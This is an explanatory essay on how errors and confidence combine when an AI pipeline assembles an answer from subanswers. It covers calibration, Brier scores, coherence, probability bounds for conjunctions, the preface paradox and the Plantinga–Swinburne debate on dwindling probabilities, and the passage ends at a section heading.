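# How errors and confidence combine when an AI pipeline assembles an answer from parts

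## What is an assembled answer, and what would make its confidence right?

An assembled answer is a final answer that a rule derives from several smaller answers, called subanswers. For instance, one can find out how long the *Titanic* stayed afloat after it hit the iceberg by looking up the times of the collision and the sinking, then subtracting the first from the second. *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of splitting questions, uses this example. Many AI systems built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language) work the same way. Such a system, called a pipeline, splits a question into subquestions, gives each one to a separate run of a model, called a model call, and derives the final answer from the results. A subanswer that the conclusion relies on is a premise.

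*DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) describes a current pipeline for questions whose answers are scattered over several documents. One example asks where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed his band. One model call writes a first subquestion, and another answers it from retrieved passages, finding that *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew. Further rounds find that Drew formed his band in Toronto and that Greyhound buses leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal. A table stores each subquestion with its answer, and a smaller model estimates the probability that the table holds enough facts to stop. A final model call then answers the original question from the table.

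That stopping probability concerns whether the facts suffice, not whether they are true. If the first lookup had named the wrong musician, every later search would have been about the wrong band. Single lookups do go wrong. On a sample of 92 questions that needed only one search, Kang and Li found that gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, was right 62% of the time when given the top five passages and 79% when given only the relevant passages among the top ten.

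A simpler pipeline makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose a small manufacturer asks an AI system whether it qualifies for a regional investment grant. The grant has five conditions, and the system turns each into a subquestion for a separate model call:

1. Is the firm registered in the region?
2. Does it employ fewer than 250 people?
3. Was its turnover last year below 50 million euros?
4. Is it free of tax debt?
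5. Has it gone three years without a grant from the same scheme?

All five calls return "yes", each with 90% confidence, and the pipeline concludes that the firm qualifies. This conclusion is a conjunction, the claim that several statements are all true. If the firm turns out to have 260 employees, it doesn't qualify, however sound the other four subanswers are. Kang and Li's pipeline could in principle get lucky, since the wrong musician might happen to come from the right city. The grant pipeline can't: its "yes" is right exactly when all five subanswers are right. (A "no" would be easier to get right, because one failed condition settles the matter.)

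### Where the final confidence comes from

The grant pipeline settles the premises first and then draws the conclusion. This is called the premise-based procedure in judgment aggregation, the study of how groups combine yes-or-no opinions on logically connected questions. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) uses the example of a court that must rule for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant breached it, and for the defendant otherwise. The judges can vote separately on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, then derive the verdict from the results. They can also vote directly on the verdict, which is the conclusion-based procedure. The same judges can reach opposite verdicts under the two procedures, and this problem also arises when a pipeline assigns several agents to each premise.

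The pipeline can also get its confidence in two ways. It can calculate it from the parts: multiplying the five 90% figures gives about 59%, which is exact if the premises are independent of one another. Alternatively, the last model call can read the five subanswers and state a number directly. The two numbers need not agree, and the last call might return 95%.

A calculated confidence can also be wrong. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the product of the step confidences can be too high or too low for the whole answer, even when the confidence at every step is exactly right.

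To judge whether the final confidence number is right, it helps to distinguish accuracy, calibration and coherence. Accuracy is how often the assembled answers are right. Calibration is whether the stated confidence matches that rate. Coherence is whether the probabilities for the premises and the conclusion fit together under the rules of probability, whatever the facts turn out to be. People tend to use "reliable" for all three, but a system can do well on one while failing another.

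### Calibration and overconfidence

The classic definition concerns weather forecasters. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which he gives a 30% chance happen in the long run. In symbols, write c for the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Calibration then requires

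Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every confidence level p that the forecaster uses.

Calibration is a property of many answers together. The manufacturer either qualifies or doesn't, and that single outcome can't show whether 90% was the right confidence. If a pipeline gives 100 assembled answers with 90% confidence each and 90 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 59 are right, it is overconfident by 31 percentage points, and if 97 are right, it is underconfident by 7. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this signed difference (mean stated confidence minus the share of right answers) the calibration gap.

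Current models can be overconfident or underconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its most confident group of answers and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the audit's clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) covers a quite different task, naming the author of a text. On that task, the Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. Correcting every model for overconfidence would therefore make some of them less well calibrated.

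### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

For example, a pipeline might give five assembled answers with 90% confidence and get four right, and give another five with 60% confidence and get three right.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, where larger groups count for more. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), define it by sorting predictions into ten such groups, or bins. For the ten answers above, two bins will do. The 90% bin has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 0.10. The 60% bin has an accuracy of 60% and no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so

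ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions in five bins and gets an ECE of 0.104. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.18 or 0.24, depending on which bin takes the one prediction that sits on a boundary. Nine predictions is a toy case, but small differences in ECE between systems deserve some suspicion.

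The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. A right answer at 90% costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one costs (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. At 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. For the ten answers above, that gives

(4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.205.

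Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. (His version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and its values are double those of the yes-or-no version used here.) Suppose the grant pipeline's assembled answers are right 59% of the time. If it states 90% on each of them, its expected score is 0.59 × 0.01 + 0.41 × 0.81, or about 0.34. If it states 59% on each, its expected score falls to about 0.24, the lowest it can get by stating the same confidence every time.

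*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's stated confidence with its success rate on open mathematical problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. An audit left 87 problems that were clear and still open. The model's mean stated probability of success on these was 61.7%, and it settled 9 of them (10.3%).

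| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share settled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Weighting each gap by its share of the 87 problems and summing gives an ECE of 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. This is an extreme case for two reasons. The probabilities were forecasts of success made before the work began, not confidence in a finished answer. The model also picked the problems using its own estimates, which tends to favour problems it overestimates.

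Accuracy alone doesn't show how good the confidence is. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and to one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%, yet their Brier scores were almost the same (0.103 and 0.105). The volunteer made up for the extra mistakes by better matching doubt to the answers that were wrong. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking one of four options at random and stating 25% confidence.

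### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster can get a low ECE without distinguishing one case from another. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster ignores the pattern and always says 50%. Another has a crystal ball, always says 0% or 100%, and is never wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a score of 0. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the general point that a forecaster who always reports the overall frequency may be calibrated and still useless to someone whose best action varies from case to case.

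A grant pipeline that attached 59% confidence to every "yes", and was right 59% of the time, would be like the first forecaster. Its confidence would be correct on average, but it wouldn't help the grant office choose which applications to check by hand.

Lin and colleagues cite Murphy's standard 1973 decomposition of the Brier score, which makes this exact. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for telling likely successes from likely failures, plus a term for the outcomes' overall uncertainty. In the ten-answer example, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.005. The two groups had accuracies of 80% and 60%, each 10 points from the overall 70%, so the reward is 0.10² = 0.01. The uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The total is 0.005 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.205, as before.

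If the model had assigned 10% to every conjecture, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.09 instead of 0.351. But its actual ratings, though too high, carried information that a constant forecast would have lost. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 0.75 or higher and 5 of the other 70, and a mathematician with limited time could use that ranking.

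### Coherent but wrong

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and a conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts. If the grant pipeline gives each premise 90% and the conclusion 95%, it breaks the second rule, and anyone can see this without knowing anything about the firm. *JevBench* (2026), a set of coherence tests, points out that such tests don't need an answer key, unlike tests of accuracy and calibration. This makes them attractive for pipelines whose answers nobody can check until much later.

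Real systems fail these tests. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, reports that the documentation of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, once showed a question and its negation whose probabilities summed to 1.19. An incoherent sum on one input doesn't prove miscalibration. In the earlier example, where it rains every other day, a model could answer "will it rain tomorrow?" with a perfect 0% or 100%, but always answer "will it stay dry?" with 50%. Each kind of answer is calibrated by itself, yet the two sum to 1.5 before a wet day and to 0.5 before a dry one. Kato uses a counterexample of this form, and proves that calibrated answers need to be coherent only on average. A violation on average therefore does show miscalibration. Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on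 average, so they can't all have been calibrated.

Passing a coherence check proves much less. Dawid showed that a coherent Bayesian, someone who forms and updates probabilities strictly by the rules, expects to be well calibrated, but that expectation is based on their own probabilities, which may be badly off. Kato makes the same point about models. A model whose answers always fit together passes every coherence check, however little those answers have to do with the truth.

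Four versions of the grant pipeline show that one of these properties can hold without another. Each version assigns 90% confidence to every premise, and its premises fail independently of one another.

| Version | Each premise right | Conclusion stated | Conclusion right | Confidence in conclusion | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 59% | overconfident | incoherent |
| B | 90% | 59% | 59% | calibrated | coherent |
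| C | 70% | 59% | 17% | overconfident | coherent |
| D | 99% | 95% | 95% | calibrated | incoherent |

Version D has an excellent conclusion, but its confidence in its premises is too low. Without an answer key, the grant office could tell that something was wrong in A and D, but it could not tell B from C because those two pipelines output the same numbers.

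## How does doubt about the premises add up in the conclusion?

Five premises at 90% each give a conclusion at 59% if they fail independently. The grant pipeline's premises may well not fail independently. If two model calls take the firm's headcount and turnover from the same set of accounts, one wrong file makes both subanswers wrong. This dependence can move the conclusion's probability away from 59%.

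### How low and how high the conclusion can go

Picture 100 firms for which the pipeline answers "yes" to all five subquestions. Each premise has a marginal probability of 0.9 (its chance of being right, taken by itself), so each of the five subanswers is wrong for 10 of the 100 firms. At best, the same 10 firms account for all the errors, and the conclusion is right for the other 90. At worst, no firm has more than one error. The errors then fall on 50 different firms, and the conclusion is right for only 50. Any share in between is possible too. For n premises with marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

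max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ Pr(all n right) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in the 1930s. They were implicit in George Boole's work of 1854.

A lottery with ten tickets and exactly one winner reaches the lower limit. For each ticket, the claim that it will lose has a probability of 0.9. Two of these claims can never be false together, so the probability that all the chosen tickets lose is exactly 0.5 for any five tickets and zero for all ten.

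| Premises | Each right | Lowest possible | Product rule | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

Even when every premise has an exact probability, the conclusion's probability can usually be narrowed only to an interval, and adding premises widens that interval. *Degradation in Probability Logic* (2014), which credits the result to Gilio, calls this effect degradation and studies it in several standard forms of argument.

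The product is also much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top. With five premises at 0.9, dependence can lower the conclusion's probability at most 9 percentage points below the product, but can raise it up to 31 points above. When the premises are nearly certain, the product and the worst case are almost equal. For example, a designer who wants at least 90% for a five-premise conclusion needs 98% for each premise if she assumes the worst about dependence, and 97.9% if she assumes independence.

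### Adams's theorem

The lower limit is easier to remember in terms of doubt. Call the uncertainty of a statement one minus its probability. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that the uncertainty of a validly derived conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

The grant pipeline has five premises with an uncertainty of 0.1 each, so its conclusion has an uncertainty of at most 0.5.

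Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, proves without algebra that the doubt about a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. A conclusion that follows from a single premise is at least as probable as that premise, since it is true whenever the premise is true. Several premises can be joined into one, so the proof only has to limit the doubt about a conjunction. Edgington represents the probabilities of two statements by matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8 in a matchbox of length 1. The matches have a total length of 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 inside the box. The overlap is the probability that both statements are true, so the doubt about the conjunction is at most 0.3, the sum of the two separate doubts. A third premise can be added by treating the first two as one and repeating the step.

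The theorem covers every conclusion that can't be false when the premises are true, whether or not logic textbooks list the pattern. In Edgington's example, someone who gives a 90% chance to Mary getting a higher mark than John, and an 80% chance to John getting a higher mark than Sue, has to give at least a 70% chance to Mary getting a higher mark than Sue. There is no such minimum for Mary beating Sue in a tennis competition, because Mary can beat John, John can beat Sue, and Sue can still beat Mary.

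A pipeline can end up in the tennis case without anyone noticing. If the grant scheme has a sixth condition that the pipeline overlooked, all five premises can be true and the conclusion false, so the 0.5 floor no longer holds. Every calculation from the premises depends on the split into subquestions being right.

Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, prove that the sum of the doubts about the premises is an upper limit on doubt about the conclusion that can't be lowered in general. If every premise is essential to the inference, doubt about the conclusion can equal the sum, or the conclusion's probability can be zero if the sum reaches 1. With ten essential premises at 10% doubt each, the conclusion's probability can therefore be zero, as in the lottery.

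Redundancy limits how much doubt adds up in a conclusion by making the conclusion depend on fewer of its premises. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 reports. If each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, the doubts add up to 10, and the theorem puts no useful limit on the doubt in the conclusion.

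"At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it is true even if 29 of the 629 reports are false. On average 6.29 reports are wrong, so the chance that 30 or more are wrong is at most 6.29/30, or about 21%, since a higher chance would raise the average. This limit holds however the errors depend on each other. If they are independent, the chance is below one in a billion.

The difference between 21% and one in a billion comes entirely from assuming independence. Adams and Levine regard that assumption as inductive, so logic can't supply it. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" when its conclusion follows from the premises but is secure only because of independence. The grant pipeline's 59% has a similar weakness. Logic alone guarantees only 50%, and the other 9 points depend on how much the errors overlap.

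### The chain rule and a shared failure

One formula is exact under any dependence. It multiplies conditional probabilities, each of which is the probability that a premise is right given that all the earlier ones are:

Pr(all n right) = Pr(A₁) × Pr(A₂ | A₁) × Pr(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × … × Pr(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule. Replacing each conditional probability with the corresponding marginal probability gives the product rule. The two rules give the same result if the premises are independent.

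Suppose that all five model calls read the firm's entry in a company register. In 8% of cases, the pipeline has pulled the entry of a different firm with a similar name, and (to keep the arithmetic simple) all five subanswers are then wrong. Each premise is still right 90% of the time overall. In the 92% of cases without a mix-up, it must therefore be right 0.90/0.92, or about 97.8%, of the time. If these remaining errors are independent,

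Pr(all five right) = 0.92 × 0.978⁵ ≈ 0.82.

The chain rule also gives 0.82. The first premise is right with probability 0.9. If it is right, there was no mix-up, so each of the other four is right with probability 0.978, and 0.9 × 0.978⁴ ≈ 0.82. The product rule gives 0.59 because it counts the same mix-up five times, once for each premise.

The conclusion's accuracy depends heavily on how much of the error is shared. If the mix-up happens in 4% of cases and each premise is still 90% accurate, the conclusion is right about 70% of the time. If it happens in 10% of cases, it accounts for all the errors, and the conclusion reaches its upper limit of 90%. Shared failures make a conjunction more likely to be correct when premise accuracy is held fixed, although they make a majority vote among agents less useful.

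Dependence can also make errors less likely to occur together. A pipeline with a fixed search budget, for example, might neglect one subquestion whenever it spends more of the budget on another. With premises at 0.9, however, this can lower the conclusion's probability by at most the 9 points between the product and the floor.

### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated product

With two premises, a single number captures the dependence. Let ρ be the correlation between the two premises being right: it is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Then

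Pr(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two premises each have a 0.9 probability of being right, the probability that both are right is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The register mix-up gives ρ = 0.78, so any two of the grant premises are both right with probability 0.88. The correlation can't fall below −0.11 here, which is its value when the two errors, each occurring 10% of the time, never occur together.

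Lin and colleagues use the extreme values of ρ to prove their Proposition 1, that multiplying perfectly calibrated step confidences can give a badly calibrated result. An agent (a model that acts in several steps) might have two steps that both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is calibrated at both steps. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, 50% is still calibrated at each step and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

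Lin and colleagues consider the objection that the second agent's first step didn't really succeed, since it left the task impossible to complete. If a step counts as right only when the task can still succeed afterwards, the first step is never right, and 50% is no longer a calibrated confidence for it. This definition removes the counterexample, but labeling a single step now requires knowing whether any successful continuation exists, which is as hard as estimating the reliability of the whole task.

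With three or more premises, the correlations between pairs don't determine the probability that all the premises are true, even when each premise's own probability is known. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the premises are that the first lands heads, the second lands heads, and the coins match. Each premise has a probability of 1/2, and any two are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The product rule gives 1/8, but all three are true whenever both coins land heads, which has a probability of 1/4. If the third premise is instead that the coins differ, the individual probabilities and pairwise correlations stay the same, but the three premises can never all be true.

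Proposition 2 therefore compares each step with the whole run before it. Let pₖ be the marginal probability that step k is right, qₖ the probability that it is right given that all earlier steps were, and Rₖ the probability that the first k steps are all right. The gap between the true reliability and the product of the marginals is

Rₙ − p₁p₂…pₙ = Σ (q₁…qₖ₋₁)(qₖ − pₖ)(pₖ₊₁…pₙ), summed over k = 2, …, n.

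The formula comes from replacing the marginals in the product with the conditional probabilities one at a time. Each replacement contributes one term. In the mix-up case, qₖ − pₖ is 0.078 at each of the last four premises, and the four terms are 0.051, 0.056, 0.061 and 0.066. They add up to 0.234, the gap between 0.590 and 0.824. Since the other factors in each term are at most 1, the total gap cannot exceed the sum of the absolute differences |qₖ − pₖ|, which is 0.31 here.

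Lin and colleagues also show what drives each difference:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁),

where ρₖ is the correlation between step k being right and everything before it being right. If none of these correlations is negative, the product of the marginals is too low or exactly right. This was the direction of the gap when Lin and colleagues measured agents on simulated household tasks.

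The last factor in the formula grows as a run gets less reliable. It is 1/3 when the earlier steps have a 90% chance of all being correct, 1 when the chance is 50%, and 3 when it is 10%. A weak correlation that hardly matters over five steps can therefore matter a lot over fifty. The same growth loosens the bound. In a typical case with 20 steps, the bound exceeds 1, and so gives no information, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

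Both propositions assume that no later step can repair an error, so they don't cover an agent that retries a failed search. Proposition 2 also uses actual success rates, whereas a pipeline multiplies stated confidences. Errors in those confidences can partly cancel the error from ignoring shared failures. Suppose the five calls each state 96% confidence, are right 90% of the time and share the 8% mix-up. The product of the stated confidences is 0.82, which matches the true success rate because the overconfidence in each premise offsets the error from ignoring the shared mix-up. If the premises were equally accurate but their errors were independent, 82% would be 22 points too high.

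Lin and colleagues point out that positive dependence alone can't explain a product that is far too high, so such a result is a reason to check the stated confidences.

Some dependence between premises disappears once confidence varies with the case. Suppose a conclusion needs five premises, and half the firms keep tidy records, for which the pipeline gets every premise right. For the other half, each premise is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each premise is then right 90% of the time overall, and the conclusion is right for all the tidy firms and 33% of the untidy ones, or 66% overall. A pipeline that states 90% for every premise and multiplies gets 59%. One that states 100% for tidy firms and 80% for untidy ones gets 100% and 33%, which are correct for both groups. The premises looked correlated only because one confidence figure covered two kinds of firm.

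### The preface paradox

A pipeline can avoid this arithmetic by dropping the percentages. Each call returns a plain "yes" if its confidence reaches a threshold, such as 90%, and the next stage treats every accepted subanswer as true. Philosophers have long known that this method has problems.

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a writer who believes each statement in their new scholarly book. Because readers have found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, the writer also believes, and admits in the preface, that this one contains some. Each of these beliefs seems sensible, but they can't all be true. Makinson quotes a real preface with such an admission, from a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics.

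If twenty independent claims each have a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A rule that accepts any statement with a probability of at least 90% therefore accepts each of the twenty claims but not their conjunction. With 45 such claims, the probability that all are true drops just below 10%, so "At least one of these claims is false" also passes the threshold. The rule then accepts all 45 claims together with the statement that they aren't all true. Even two independent premises can fail the threshold together, at about 85%, when each passes it at 92%.

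Makinson's own tentative reply is that a belief can be rational by itself without belonging to a rational set of beliefs. On this view, the example shows only that each of the author's beliefs is rational. He admits that this may be unwelcome, because an author who wants a rational set of beliefs has to change some of them, and the example gives no basis for choosing which.

Another reply gives up closure under conjunction, the principle that anyone who accepts A and accepts B may also accept "A and B". The author can then accept every statement in the book without accepting the book as a whole. Makinson's later paper *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) treats the principle as unreliable for uncertain inference and studies systems of logic without it. The paper also partly restores the principle as a "lossy" rule. For probabilities, Adams's theorem limits the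 loss, since the uncertainty of "A and B" is at most the uncertainty of A plus the uncertainty of B.

An author may be able to tolerate giving up the principle, but doing so is awkward for the grant pipeline, because its whole job is to join five accepted premises. Without the principle, the pipeline could accept all five and still have no justification for drawing a conclusion from them.

Edgington prefers to carry degrees of belief forward. On this view, the principle is nearly right when used once, but each further use makes the result less certain. Degrees of belief also explain behaviour better than a division into believers and non-believers. Two people may both believe there won't be a storm, but the one who is virtually certain of this takes out his boat, while the one who thinks it only more likely than not stays ashore. A pipeline that passes on only "yes" loses this difference.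 The next stage treats a premise at 91% the same as one at 99.9%, although the first leaves 90 times as much doubt.

This seems the better reply for a pipeline, but degrees of belief alone are not enough. A final call that receives only five confidences of 90% can place the conclusion only between 50% and 90%. To narrow that range, it also needs the sources of the subanswers. A note that four of the five rest on the same register entry can help more than another decimal place on each confidence.

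### True conclusions from false premises

For some questions, the answer can be right even though a premise is wrong. Suppose the manufacturer asks a looser question, whether it can get any regional funding at all, and the pipeline says yes because the firm seems to meet the conditions of this one grant. If the firm fails a condition, it may still qualify for another scheme. Say the chance of that is 30%. With independent premises,

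Pr(conclusion true) = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.30 ≈ 0.71.

The 1 is there because the conclusion follows from the premises. The conclusion is therefore at least as probable as the conjunction of the premises, and the second term is the difference between the two probabilities. The size of that term depends on the question. A pipeline that looks up a city through a chain of names will seldom reach the right city by accident, but a pipeline choosing between only two possible answers is much more likely to be right by luck.

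The 30% may also change when the errors change. With the register mix-up, the probability of the conjunction is 0.82, and the same formula gives 0.88. But in nearly half of the cases where the conjunction fails, all five subanswers are now wrong. A firm that misses every condition of one grant may have a much smaller chance of another than a firm that is ten employees over the limit. A pipeline that adds the second term needs to estimate it for the failures it actually has.

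### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

We can test this on a real chain of reasoning from the philosophy of religion. Richard Swinburne argued that historical evidence, without any appeal to faith, makes the central claims of Christianity probable. Plantinga (2000), in *Why Necessary?*, a section of his book *Warranted Christian Belief*, replied that such a case depends on several uncertain stages and that its probability dwindles with each one. He takes the central claims to be that humans need salvation, that Jesus was God incarnate, that his death atoned for sin, and that salvation is open to everyone. He gives each stage what he considers a generous probability, conditional on shared background knowledge and all the earlier stages.

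| Stage | Plantinga's estimate |
|---|---|
| God exists | at least 0.9 |
| God would make some revelation to humankind | 0.9–1 |
| Jesus's teachings can be sensibly extended to the central claims | 0.7–0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6–0.8 |
| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension of those teachings to the central claims is true | 0.7–0.9 |

Multiplying the lower ends gives 0.21, and the midpoints give about 0.35. Plantinga concludes that someone with only this evidence should be agnostic.

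The multiplication is valid. Plantinga uses conditional probabilities, so the chain rule applies and he doesn't need to assume that the stages are independent. But the result is the probability that every stage holds, which is only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. Plantinga acknowledges this, using a party as his example. Paul will be there with probability 0.9, and if he is, Eleonore will come with probability 0.9. Her chance of being there is then at least 0.81, and he explains in a footnote that she might also come without Paul. If she had a 0.5 chance of coming when Paul was absent, her overall chance would be 0.86.

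A probability of "at least 0.35" could be 0.9, so the lower bound alone doesn't show that the central claims are doubtful. Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, complains that Plantinga acknowledges this point but draws no conclusion from it. The central claims could be true even if a premise in the argument is false. For instance, God might have endorsed the teaching of the church that Jesus founded even if that teaching wasn't a sensible extension of what Jesus taught.

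If the claims had a 30% chance of being true whenever some stage failed, their probability would rise from 0.35 to about 0.55. But some stages can't be bypassed, because they are part of what Swinburne wants to establish. He grants this of some stages, including the resurrection, and it is plainly true of God's existence. If the resurrection keeps its midpoint probability of 0.7 as long as God exists, whatever happens at the two stages in between, the probability of the conclusion can't exceed 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. So on Plantinga's own figures, other routes could raise the probability a good deal without making the case strong.

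Swinburne also denies that long arguments have to end in doubt. If 90 widgets picked at random from a batch of 100 are all red, it seems reasonable to give a probability of 0.9 to the claim that all 100 are. For that claim to be true, each of the ten remaining widgets must be red, so the probabilities of each being red, given that all the earlier ones are, have to average about 0.99. They can be that high because the other red widgets make each one likely to be red. A page of good history about Julius Caesar may likewise contain many statements that are very probable together. One can infer little from the number of steps in an argument without knowing the conditional probabilities.

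His other objection is that Plantinga fixes all the evidence at the start and then adds claims. On fixed evidence, adding a claim to a conjunction can never make it more probable, but if each new claim arrives with new evidence, its probability can rise. Lydia McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, makes the same objection more sharply, arguing that Plantinga mistook the probability of God's existence before the historical evidence for a ceiling on the probability of the resurrection after it.

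She uses an email as a comparison. Someone who has never heard of Croatia receives a message from a Croatian who wants to discuss philosophy. The recipient had no reason to expect it, but once it arrives, the specific claim that this man exists and is interested in philosophy becomes very probable. The general claim that there are Croatians becomes more probable with it.

Timothy McGrew began this line of criticism in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004), and Plantinga responded in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006). According to the philosopher William Lane Craig, on a page hosted by Biola University, Plantinga accepted McGrew's analysis and said that his objection applied only to the way Swinburne had first set out the argument. Craig defends the historical argument, so he is not a neutral source. But it is mathematically true that new evidence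 can raise the probability of a conjunction above the earlier probability of any of its parts.

Whether it does so in this case depends on how strong the evidence is. Lydia McGrew recounts Thomas Crisp's 2009 attempt to revive a version of the dwindling argument. Crisp starts with a probability of about 0.5 for God's existence and asks how much more likely the historical evidence is if God exists than if not. He doubts that anyone can say, but tries a ratio of 2 to 1, which raises the probability to 0.67. Swinburne's figures for a related comparison were 0.1 and 0.001, a ratio of 100 to 1, which would raise 0.5 to 0.99. McGrew argues that such a ratio can be large even when both probabilities are small and hard to estimate separately. The dispute is by then about how well fraud, hallucination or legend would explain the evidence, and has little to do with the number of steps.

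One reply to Plantinga goes too far, and a pipeline can make the same mistake. Portugal (2012), in *Plantinga and the Bayesian Justification of Beliefs*, treats Plantinga's stages as pieces of evidence. A sceptic starts by giving the central claims a probability of 0.1. Taking God's existence into account raises this to 0.45, God's readiness to reveal something raises it to 0.81, and the stage about Jesus's teachings raises it to 0.91. Portugal compares the stages to the clues in a murder case. A knife by the body and Jones's fingerprints on the knife are each improbable beforehand, but together they make it likely that Jones was the murderer.

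But a detective has seen the knife, whereas Portugal's sceptic hasn't observed that God exists and gives it a probability of only 0.2. The 0.45 is the probability of the central claims if God exists, so the sceptic's overall probability for them is still 0.1. Plantinga had warned against this step, writing that "we can't simply annex the intermediate propositions" to what we already know.

In a pipeline, the retrieved documents are the evidence, and the subanswers are the intermediate propositions. When one call passes "the firm has 240 employees" to the next as a plain fact, though it was only 90% probable, every later step ignores the 10% chance that it is wrong. A pipeline can also understate its confidence. Suppose the second call takes the headcount from the firm's website and states 90%. The third call then opens the audited accounts to check the turnover and finds that they also list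 240 employees. That might raise the headcount premise to 99%. If the turnover premise is right 98% of the time when the headcount is, the probability that both are right is 97%, which is higher than the original 90% for the headcount alone. A pipeline that multiplies the confidences as each call first stated them would still use 90% for the headcount.

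## Do language models make the same mistakes?

Narrowing the 50% to 90% range for the grant pipeline's conclusion requires measuring how much the errors in its premises overlap. Most researchers have measured overlap by giving several models the same question and counting how often they fail together. But the probability that all the premises are true depends on whether a pipeline that gets a firm's headcount wrong also tends to get its turnover or its tax debt wrong. There is much less data on this second kind of overlap, and it is easy to confuse with the first.

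### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

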